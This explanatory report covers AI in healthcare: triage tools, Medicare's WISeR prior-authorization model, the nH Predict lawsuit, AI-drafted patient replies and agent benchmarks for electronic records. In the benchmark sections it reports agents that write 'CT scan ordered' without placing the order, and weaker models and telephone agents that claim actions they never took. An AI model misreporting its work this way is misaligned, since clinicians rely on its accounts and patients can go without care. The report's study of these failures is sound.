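Researchers can measure under-triage more directly by testing software on invented patients whose urgency doctors have already agreed on. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health this way. The consumer product, which OpenAI had launched in January, advises people on how soon to seek care. It does not allocate appointments, and users can ignore its advice.

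Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of low-risk cases, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). The under-triaged emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and impending respiratory failure, for which it advised evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It appears to have rated 48% of emergencies and 35% of non-urgent cases correctly, though some summaries give these figures as its error rates.

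ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it did worse when the case description played down the symptoms, as real patients often do. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for the resulting shift towards less urgent care, which is a very strong effect.

Digital Health Insights reported a case of early respiratory failure in which ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but told the patient to wait. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have thought the system had understood the case.

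The 52% comes from cases the researchers designed as a stress test, so it does not estimate how often the product fails real users. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for many of the failures. Real users can also add details or ask again. The study came out within two months of the launch, so its results may not apply to later versions.

The rate does not apply to Smart Triage either, because its rules work differently. If a system that allocated appointments did perform this badly, it would miss 52 urgent cases in the example above, and the 5% random review would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. Random reviews of this size can detect a system that misses many urgent patients, but not one that misses a few.

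### Receptionists and telephone lines

At many English practices, the usual alternative to triage software is a telephone queue that opens at eight in the morning and serves whoever gets through first, regardless of urgency. A receptionist can hear that a caller is short of breath or confused, which a web form cannot. But receptionists usually have no clinical training, and their judgements vary. Shaw and colleagues concluded that more research is needed on how human and AI triage errors compare.

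The national NHS 111 service also relies on fixed algorithms, with call handlers and clinicians involved in some cases. When information is limited, it may deliberately send people to a higher level of care than they need. This reduces under-triage but sends more patients to busy emergency departments.

Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared the online version of NHS 111 with two general chatbots, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. NHS 111 under-triaged one of five emergencies, while the chatbots under-triaged none. Five emergencies provide little evidence about which is safer, because a system that misses 45% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of recognising all five.

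Shaw and colleagues write that fully automated triage is not widespread in the NHS and that people still make the final decisions when AI is involved. At the Groves, however, the system allocated 91% of appointments without staff. Shaw and colleagues were describing systems that combine machine learning with rules, so their account may not cover a purely rule-based product. Their evaluation of AI triage in the NHS is due to finish in January 2027.

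Other English products keep a person involved. In *How AI helps your GP understand your request*, Accurx tells patients when AI has generated some of their questions and says that the practice will review the request as usual. The NHS App's AI triage tool is due to reach all users by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. NHS England promises in a blog post, *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion*, that the app's triage will include clinical review, but a review can happen before or after the patient acts on the result.

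In Portugal, nurses review the decisions that UpHill makes for the national health line. In its conference report, AuntMinnieEurope calls UpHill an agent. UpHill would meet the definition if it rated patients with a learned AI model rather than fixed rules and its decisions took effect without waiting for a nurse. AuntMinnieEurope does not report whether either condition is met or how many decisions nurses changed.

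The same health line, SNS 24, offers digital triage for respiratory symptoms, but it is unclear whether UpHill provides it. According to The Portugal News' *Triagem digital para problemas de saúde respiratória*, a caller who chooses this option receives a text message with a link and a code and completes an assessment online. The system then refers the caller to the emergency medical service, to a health professional who confirms the assessment, or to care at home. If professionals check only the second group, as this description suggests, nobody checks the patients who stay at home, for whom under-triage would be most harmful.

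### Ways back for the patient

A patient who thinks Smart Triage has given her too late an appointment can change it through the link in her confirmation or submit a new request. If her symptoms have worsened, her new answers may produce a higher category, but under the system's rules the same answers will produce the same category. Rapid Health acknowledges that some patients exaggerate to be seen sooner. Others may learn to do so after a first request fails, which would make the answers less useful for everyone.

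Phoning the practice is more promising because a person can question the result. Rapid Health argues that Smart Triage does not make automated decisions as data-protection law defines them, partly because patients can contact the practice when self-booking is unavailable. But a patient whose condition was rated less urgent than it is may well have been offered an appointment, so she has less reason to call.

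She can also contact NHS 111, which will ask its own questions, or go to an emergency department without the practice's permission. In Portugal, patients in most local health units have had to call the telephone triage line SNS 24 before going to an emergency department since 2024, according to *The growing pains of the 2024/2025 Portugal’s NHS telephone triage system*. The paper also reports that the rollout came without matching investment in infrastructure. A patient who distrusts the line's first answer may therefore have to call the same line again.

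All these routes depend on the patient noticing that something is wrong. Smart Triage's confirmation email helps by explaining what to do if she is unwell. It would help more if it also listed her main answers, perhaps behind a login to protect her privacy, and the symptoms for which she should call the same day.

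## Insurance approvals and denials

When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient or her doctor is normally told in writing. This makes errors in prior authorization easier to notice than errors in triage, where a patient may never find out that software rated her condition as less urgent than it was. Reversing a mistaken refusal still takes time and effort, and most refusals go unchallenged.

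### From the doctor's order to the insurer's answer

Suppose a doctor orders a spinal injection for a patient with back pain. The clinic checks whether the patient's insurer requires approval, collects the notes and scans that support the request, and sends them through a website or by fax. The insurer compares them with its criteria, such as whether the patient has already tried physical therapy. It then approves the request, denies it or asks for more information.

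Clinics and insurers now both use software for part of this work. Agents for clinics can collect information, move between software systems and keep working until they reach a result, according to PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Agents Help Patients Get Care Faster*. Insurers' software reads the documents and checks them against the criteria. It may approve clear cases by itself and pass the rest to a clinician, sometimes with a recommendation to deny. A system that issues approvals is close to an agent, while one that only recommends is decision support.

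A clinic's agent can cause a wrong decision too. If it leaves the physical therapy notes out of a request for an injection, the insurer may refuse the injection even though the patient qualifies. If it copies an old note saying she completed six weeks of therapy when she stopped after two, the insurer may approve the injection based on false information. The patient usually sees the insurer's answer but not the request, so she has little chance of spotting either mistake.

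### Medicare's WISeR model

Private insurers publish little about how their software reaches decisions, but the US government has published detailed rules for one programme. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) run Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people. About half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage and often require prior authorization. Traditional Medicare rarely requires it. In 2024, traditional Medicare received about two requests per 100 members, compared with 170 in Medicare Advantage, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

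Some people chose traditional Medicare to avoid relying on private insurers. In HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma, said she pays more for it because she did not want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies".

In January 2026, CMS began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which adds AI-assisted review to traditional Medicare in six states through 2031. A different company reviews requests in each state. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

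The model covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse. They include steroid injections into the spine, fusion of neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, implanted nerve stimulators and devices for incontinence. DLA Piper (2026) also lists the diagnosis and treatment of impotence. The model includes skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, only in states where Medicare already had local rules for them. It excludes emergency care, inpatient-only services and any service whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

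A clinic can choose between two routes, which CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out:

- **Ask first.** The company normally answers within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval is valid for 120 days.
- **Treat first.** Medicare holds the clinic's bill while the company reviews it. The clinic has 45 days to send the records, and the company decides within three days of receiving them. If the records don't arrive, Medicare refuses to pay.

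If a clinic treats a patient before requesting approval, the patient avoids the wait, but the clinic cannot be sure it will be paid. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the model, argues that this risk in practice forces clinics to request approval first.

Software may approve a request, but it may not refuse one for medical reasons on its own. A clinician with relevant expertise must first review the case and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria. In Washington, Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* promises that this clinician is always a licensed, board-certified physician. Cohere Health told reporters that its technology is "never used to deny care". Neither company's statement covers how long the clinician spends on a refusal or how often the clinician overrules the software, and the participant guide sets no minimum review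 time. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* worry that busy reviewers will defer to the software.

### How the companies earn money

CMS pays the companies a share of what their refusals save, and nothing for an approval. For each refusal before treatment that qualifies, the payment is

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

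The benchmark is Medicare's average spending in that region when a patient gets the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the companies were involved. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed.

For a hypothetical procedure with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, the company earns $450 for a refusal with the best quality score and $405 with the worst. But it earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company then approves it. It also loses the payment if someone wins an appeal against Medicare's refusal to pay the bill.

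CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the payment rules discourage wrong refusals because the companies bear the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits their decisions and can remove a company that is often wrong.

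In the invented example, a successful challenge costs the company $450, and the worst quality score costs it $45 per refusal. The larger penalty applies only if the clinic or the patient contests the refusal. If neither does, the main protection is an audit, which usually has little effect on the company's pay. Removing the company from the model would be a much stronger penalty, but CMS would have to be willing to do it.

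### After a refusal

The letter to the clinic, with a copy to the patient, must explain the refusal in detail and describe what the clinic can do next. The clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes, normally with another three-day wait each time. With a resubmission, the doctor can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition, and the company must decide within 24 hours of that conversation. The company must also tell the clinic about clinically appropriate alternatives to the refused treatment.

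A formal appeal is harder to get because Medicare's appeals system deals with refused bills. The clinic must first treat the patient, bill Medicare and be refused payment. Before treatment, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. An appeal is therefore available only to a patient who can get the treatment before anyone knows who will pay. Few clinics or patients are likely to take that risk for an expensive implant.

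Since July 2026, some clinics have been able to skip the reviews. To qualify, a clinic must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved.

### Results and complaints so far

The best evidence on WISeR's effects is a JAMA research letter from the University of Minnesota and Brown University, as summarised by TechTarget. In the first six months, use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15%. WISeR probably caused these declines, because use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly.

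The researchers could not tell from procedure counts whether the missing care was wasteful. Some patients probably avoided a procedure that would not have helped them, others may have gone without one they needed, and some may have had the procedure after June. Telling these groups apart would require following the refused patients to find out what happened to their pain, wounds or incontinence.

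Clinics complained about delays from the start. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every three months. This year he made one trip and learned that he needed approval, then made a second to get the injection. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, and Arizona doctors said they waited weeks to speak with a reviewer. In Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, doctors at the University of Washington report "blanket denials" and patients left waiting in pain.

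The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme and obtained about 1,800 pages. The records show that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to fix problems within the first three months. According to EFF, one of them, Virtix, had to submit a corrective action plan, and two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in that period. Campaigners call thousands of these refusals inappropriate, but confirming that would require checking the individual cases against Medicare's criteria.

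In Texas, the company and federal officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of requests under its older prior authorization programmes in the 2024 fiscal year. The gap may reflect stricter review, but CMS also chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, and clinics new to the process probably left out documents. Humata's chief executive acknowledged an "aggressive rollout", and other companies were still adding features in the spring.

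In May, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. Representative Suzan DelBene of Washington sponsored a bill to roll it back, and in the summer Senate Democrats tried to end it but lost a party-line vote. CMS plans to add more services, according to internal documents that EFF obtained. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that these could include cancer care, MRI scans, air ambulances and a procedure for examining the heart. Delaying some of these would be far more dangerous than delaying the services WISeR covers now.

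### The case for review

Unnecessary procedures cost money and can injure patients. A nerve stimulator that does not help still exposes the patient to surgery and the risk of infection. In its call for companies to join the WISeR model, CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasteful. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more, and until WISeR its contractors reviewed only a small percentage of claims before paying them, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026).

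Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and the total reached $10.3 billion. The health department's inspector general warned of possible fraud. In January 2026, CMS cut the price it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* concludes that the price cut will probably save far more than WISeR's reviews. The other WISeR services together cost about $2 billion nationally in 2024, less than 1% of Medicare's spending on outpatient care and doctors' services.

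An earlier programme better supports the government's case. Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. CMS then extended the programme nationwide because it met the agency's requirements, which included maintaining access and quality.

Software can also shorten the wait for patients whose requests clearly meet the criteria. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers answered half of standard requests within about a day, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). KFF attributes this at least partly to technology. If software only issues approvals, its mistakes mostly cost the insurer money, but patients bear the risk when the software also influences which requests a clinician refuses.

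### What happens to 100 denials

In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed, according to KFF's August 2026 analysis, which has the latest figures. The insurers did not have to publish how many denials that 67% represents, so the full calculation needs the 2024 data, which cover the whole market.

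In 2024, insurers denied all or part of 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. For every 100 denials:

appealed = 100 × 0.115 = 11.5

overturned = 11.5 × 0.807 = 9.3

| Outcome | Of 100 denials |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 88.5 |
| Appealed and overturned, at least in part | 9.3 |
| Appealed and upheld | 2.2 |

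More than 80% of appeals succeeded, but they reversed only about 9% of denials because nobody appealed about 3.6 million of them. Those denials stayed in place unless the doctor obtained approval another way, such as through a new request.

The 80.7% success rate may not hold for denials that were never appealed, because the appealed cases are not a random sample. Doctors have more reason to appeal when the evidence is strong, the treatment matters and somebody at the clinic has time. The published data are consistent with an 80.7% success rate in the uncontested cases, which would make about 81 of every 100 denials reversible, but also with a 20% rate, which would make about 27 reversible.

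A successful appeal does not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

Insurers' own figures suggest that the share of denials reversed depends heavily on how many are appealed. At Kaiser, members or their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won 51% of those appeals, so fewer than one in 100 denials were reversed on appeal. At CVS Health, they appealed 19.9% of denials and the company reversed more than 90% of those, or at least 18 in 100 denials overall, according to California Insider. Kaiser may make fewer mistakes because it runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors. Its members may also be less likely to appeal. These figures aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes to the difference.

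The 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and standard requests, so the drop from 80.7% does not show that appeals became harder to win in 2025.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known court case about software and insurance denials concerns nH Predict, an older kind of system from naviHealth, a subsidiary that UnitedHealth has since renamed. UnitedHealth says the system considers a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities to help plan her recovery after a hospital stay. It is a predictive system, not an agent, because its forecasts have no effect until somebody acts on them, and the dispute is about who did so and how.

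The estate of Gene Lokken and other Medicare Advantage members or their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to deny coverage, overriding doctors and ending payment for nursing facility care too early. They also claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that this shows a high error rate. As with KFF's figures, the success rate among appealed denials does not give the error rate among all denials.

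Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that runs the tool, says physicians follow CMS guidance to decide what is medically necessary. A spokesperson called claims that naviHealth makes coverage decisions "false" (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's).

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that the company broke its contracts. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court let the plaintiffs demand evidence about the tool because plan documents had stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions.

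On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. The order covers what the company wanted the tool to achieve and whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement, according to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026). On 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally limits lawsuits that would undo terms a regulator has approved. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

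None of these rulings decides whether nH Predict replaced a doctor's judgement or whether any denial was wrong. The plaintiffs needed more than two years of litigation to win access to documents that could show how the company used nH Predict.

Federal investigators have examined the same kind of care but have not ruled on the tool. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations denied 12% of requests for nursing facility care, according to an inspector general's report described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Rates ranged from 0.4% to 23% across the organisations, and the three largest denied more than most of the others. The range could mean that some insurers are too strict, but it could also reflect differences in their patients or in the requests they receive.

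### What patients and doctors are told

Since January 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to give a specific reason for each denial and to decide standard requests within seven days, down from 14. The deadlines and the routes after a refusal vary between programmes:

| | WISeR | Medicare Advantage | Federal insurance marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decision | Normally 3 days | 7 days | 15 days |
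| Urgent decision | 2 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Appeal before treatment | No, only after Medicare refuses the bill | Yes | Yes |
| If the insurer upholds its refusal | Medicare's usual appeal levels | Automatic independent review | No automatic outside review |

The automatic review may explain part of the high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that knowing an outsider will see the case next leads insurers to look more closely at an appeal. In the federal marketplace, where no such review follows automatically, insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials in 2025.

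Doctors may also try to settle a denial by telephone. In a letter to doctors, the insurer SilverSummit Healthplan (2026) announced that from 17 August these calls would no longer reverse denials of hospital stays or care after them. Doctors can still ask for an explanation, but they need a formal appeal to change the decision.

Patients learn much less about AI's role. The federal rule requires insurers to give a reason for a denial but not to explain how they reached it, and CMS's list of what a WISeR letter must contain does not mention AI. A doctor may therefore read that the records don't show enough physical therapy without knowing whether a clinician checked the records or accepted the software's finding. Knowing would help the doctor decide whether to resubmit the request with a missing document or talk to the reviewer about one that was misread.

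Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software used in these decisions must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. Insurers must describe their use of such software in written policies, which give patients a general picture but do not explain individual denials. The law applies to insurers that California regulates, while Medicare Advantage falls mostly under federal law.

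A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Researchers could then compare how often appeals overturn those decisions with how often they overturn other decisions, which current figures do not allow.

### When approval comes too late

Patients can notice a refusal quickly because it arrives in writing, so most of the delay comes from correcting it. At the start of 2026, Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington State, could not walk because of back pain. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Virtix refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and approval took another four. He eventually got the injection, after weeks of pain that the reversal could not undo.

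For some treatments, the delay also changes the result. In an invented example, an 80-year-old woman is learning to walk again in a nursing facility after breaking her hip. After 14 days, her insurer refuses to pay for a longer stay. Her daughter appeals, and the insurer reverses its decision three weeks later.

If the family could afford to keep her in the facility, the insurer can refund the cost, which undoes nearly all the harm. If they could not, she spent those three weeks at home without daily therapy, when it would have helped most, and she may have become weaker or fallen again. The insurer can pay for three weeks of therapy now, but she starts in worse condition and may never walk as well as she would have. Either case counts as one overturned denial in the appeal statistics.

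A fast appeal would help a patient whose insurer stops paying for her care, and so would a rule that the insurer must keep paying until the appeal is decided. The insurer would then sometimes pay for unnecessary care, and it might not be able to recover the money from the patient or the facility. For care that cannot wait, the rule would shift the cost of a slow correction from the patient to the insurer, which also controls how quickly it reviews the case.

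## Agents that write in the patient's record

AI writes a growing part of the medical record, and most US hospitals already use it to document visits. Patients get a letter when an insurer refuses coverage, but nobody notifies them of a mistake in their record. Doctors, insurers and other software may rely on that mistake for years.

### What AI writes and who confirms it

The most familiar use of these agents is writing visit notes from recorded conversations. Each note stays a draft until the clinician signs it. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot and Oracle Health's Clinical AI Agent work this way, and Epic, the largest supplier of EHRs to American hospitals, has built its own version.

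Epic presented three AI assistants in August 2025: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff. The charting tool, Chart with Art, can search a patient's data by itself and prefill a set of orders, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres. A prefilled order has no effect until a clinician signs it, but the software has already picked the tests and doses, so the clinician starts from its proposal.

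AI also drafts replies to the messages that patients send through a clinic's website or app. Clinics had reason to want this help because the number of these messages rose by 157% during the pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The model reads the message and usually some of the patient's chart, then writes an answer that a clinician can send, edit or throw away.

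Some software acts without waiting for a clinician. The handbook describes inbox tools that sort patients' messages and, in some configurations, also send replies. Prior authorization agents can submit a request to an insurer without anyone starting the process by hand.

| What the AI produces | Who confirms it | Without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note | The clinician signs it | It stays a draft |
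| Prefilled order | The clinician signs it | Nobody carries it out |
| Reply to a patient | Usually a clinician, but not in every configuration | It usually stays unsent |
| Sorting of messages | Often nobody beforehand | The message goes to the chosen inbox |
| Prior authorization request | Sometimes nobody | It goes to the insurer |

### Whether a click amounts to a review

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes before they sign or click to approve its work. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies.

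Of 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies, at least 13 missed each of the four errors, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician addressed all four. The other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics noted. Physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates.

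These figures allow a rough count of what the 20 physicians did with each erroneous draft:

| What the physician did | Physicians out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent it without any edit | 7–9 |
| Edited it but left the error | 4–8 |
| Corrected the error | 5–7 |

The middle row matters because a hospital might take edits as proof that its clinicians review the drafts. In the simulation, nearly half of the physicians who edited an erroneous draft still left the error in.

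The required click therefore stopped about a third of the errors, far fewer than most patients would expect a doctor's review to catch. The physicians did not seem worried; in a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

The study was small, and physicians may notice more errors when they know the patient. But more than one in five drafts contained an error, and people tend to check less carefully when errors are rarer, so physicians may miss a larger share of errors in more accurate drafts. The study had no group of physicians replying without AI, so it cannot show whether the drafts made the replies worse.

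Wrong AI suggestions may mislead even experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

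In real clinics, clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large New York health system. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, but the software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in other pilots, and clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used.

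One reason may be that the drafts often missed the clinical context, according to a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations reported in Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

It is much easier to throw away a useless draft than to spot one wrong fact in a good one. As the drafts improve, clinicians will probably keep more of them and read each one less closely. The clinicians whom Mache and colleagues interviewed in Germany expected to remain responsible for what agents do, which would include any errors they miss in the drafts they accept.

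### Tests in a simulated record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can work directly in a patient's record. It gives them 300 tasks in a simulated electronic health record system built from the de-identified records of about 100 real patients. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote the tasks, and an agent has at most eight rounds to finish each one, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models.

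Half of the tasks only require reading, such as looking up a patient's latest laboratory result. The other half can require a change, such as recording a measurement, ordering a test or prescribing potassium if the patient's level is low. The agent uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging data between health software systems. It reads data with GET requests and creates new entries with POST requests.

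The best model in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed 85.33% of the tasks that only involved reading the record, but 54.00% of those that could change it.

Errors in writing to the record are also worse for patients than failed searches. If a search fails, the record stays as it was and someone can search again. A wrong order may lead to treatment, and a wrong entry changes what the next doctor reads. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a general survey of agents, classes reading as low-risk and writing as high-risk and irreversible. "Irreversible" is too strong for most entries in a health record, because staff can correct them, but the consequences often can't be undone.

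Scores have since risen a lot:

- **A second version of the agent.** A Stanford team including Chen gave GPT-4.1 better instructions and tools, so that it no longer had to write requests by hand. It completed 91.0% of the tasks, or 98.0% when it could keep notes on its earlier failures. The tasks come from only ten templates, so those notes may have taught it the test's habits as much as the work.
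- **Newer models.** In July 2026, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, reported 94.0% for their company's own medical model, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. The company ran these tests itself, with a different setup from the original.

According to the company, its starting model often identified the right clinical action but produced an order that the server rejected because the order lacked a required field or used the wrong code. This helps explain why writing in the record is harder than reading it.

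The original MedAgentBench cannot detect such rejections because it never carries out a change. It checks that the agent's request has a readable format, reports success to the agent and then grades the transcript. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by showing that agents sent 189 requests for tests or services and none were in the simulated record afterwards. When the researchers sent the requests to the real server software, it rejected some that the benchmark had reported to the agent as successful.

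Bellibatlu and colleagues mainly tested whether an agent acts the same way each time it gets the same task. They gave two small models the same 50 tasks five times each, with identical inputs. At a setting that allows more random variation, the larger model placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between attempts in all 43. It placed an order in only some of the attempts in 26 tasks, and it changed a code, a dose or the substance to be measured in 28.

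The benchmark's score did not reflect much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, every run received the same failing mark, although the agent's orders differed between runs. A doctor investigating a wrong order could therefore rerun the agent on the same patient and get a different order. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial products.

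### Longer tasks, and orders that do not exist

Agents score lower on *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a more realistic test with 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. An agent has to search the record, reach a conclusion, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 steps on average. The test system carries out the orders, and a program then checks whether they exist.

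GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt. The researchers estimated its chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts at only 28.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, completing 31.7% in a single attempt. Newer models have come out since May 2026 and may do better.

About half of the failed steps were clinical reasoning errors, usually a missing detail such as a dose or a plan for monitoring. Failures to carry out an action were fewer but harder to notice. In the most common of these, the agent described the correct action in its note but never created the order.

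If an agent writes "CT scan ordered" in a note but no order exists, the doctor who signs the note sees a sensible plan, and the next doctor assumes that the patient is waiting for her scan, but the radiology department has nothing to schedule. Telephone agents make the same kind of mistake when they announce a booking they did not make. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, found that weaker models also claimed clinical actions they had not taken, while the stronger models it tested rarely did. A clinic can catch this error with a simple software check that compares each note with the list of orders.

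Faults in the record system cause further errors. An order may go through while the confirmation gets lost, for example, and an agent that tries again may then create a duplicate. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested agents under such faults, with and without a safeguard. The results varied by model:

- GPT-OSS improved on both measures in one set of tests. Its successes rose from 519 to 726 out of 732, and the number of cases in which it left the record in an unsafe state fell from 62 to 0 out of 435.
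- Qwen3.5 also stopped leaving unsafe records in those tests, but its successes fell from 481 to 297.
- Ministral succeeded more often overall in another set. But among cases that needed an action, the number of unsafe records rose from 172 to 307 out of 504.

A hospital looking only at the success rate would have thought the safeguard helped Ministral. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a layer of healthcare software placed around an agent. With the layer, agents checked their own results better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and test. But GPT-5.4's success rate on administrative tasks fell from 26.7% to 10.5%, even though it completed more of the individual steps.

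### What the audit log holds and omits

Staff who suspect that an agent has written something wrong will probably start with the EHR's audit log. A typical entry lists the user, the patient, the time, the part of the record, and whether the user viewed, created or changed it. The New York researchers used such logs to measure how often clinicians used the AI's drafts, so at least one deployed system records whether a draft was used.

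The log usually omits other details besides the software's reasons. These may include the draft as it stood before the clinician's edits and the passages of the chart that the model read. It also doesn't record whether the clinician read the draft, although the time between opening and signing it is a good hint. A clinician who signed a two-page note five seconds after opening it did not review it.

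FHIR has two kinds of record that could fill many of these gaps. A Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from. An AuditEvent record describes something that happened in the system, including somebody merely looking at the data. Suppose a note-writing agent adds epilepsy to a patient's list of diagnoses and Dr Lee approves it:

| What an investigator needs | Where FHIR can hold it | Example |
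|---|---|---|
| The entry that changed | Provenance, "target" | Epilepsy, on the list of diagnoses |
| The software that wrote it | Provenance, "agent" | The clinic's note-writing agent |
| The model version | The linked record for that software | Version 4.2 |
| The source data | Provenance, "entity" | Recording of the visit on 3 March |
| The person who approved it | Provenance, a second "agent" | Dr Lee, as verifier |
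| Each access to the chart | AuditEvent | The software read the old notes at 10:42 |

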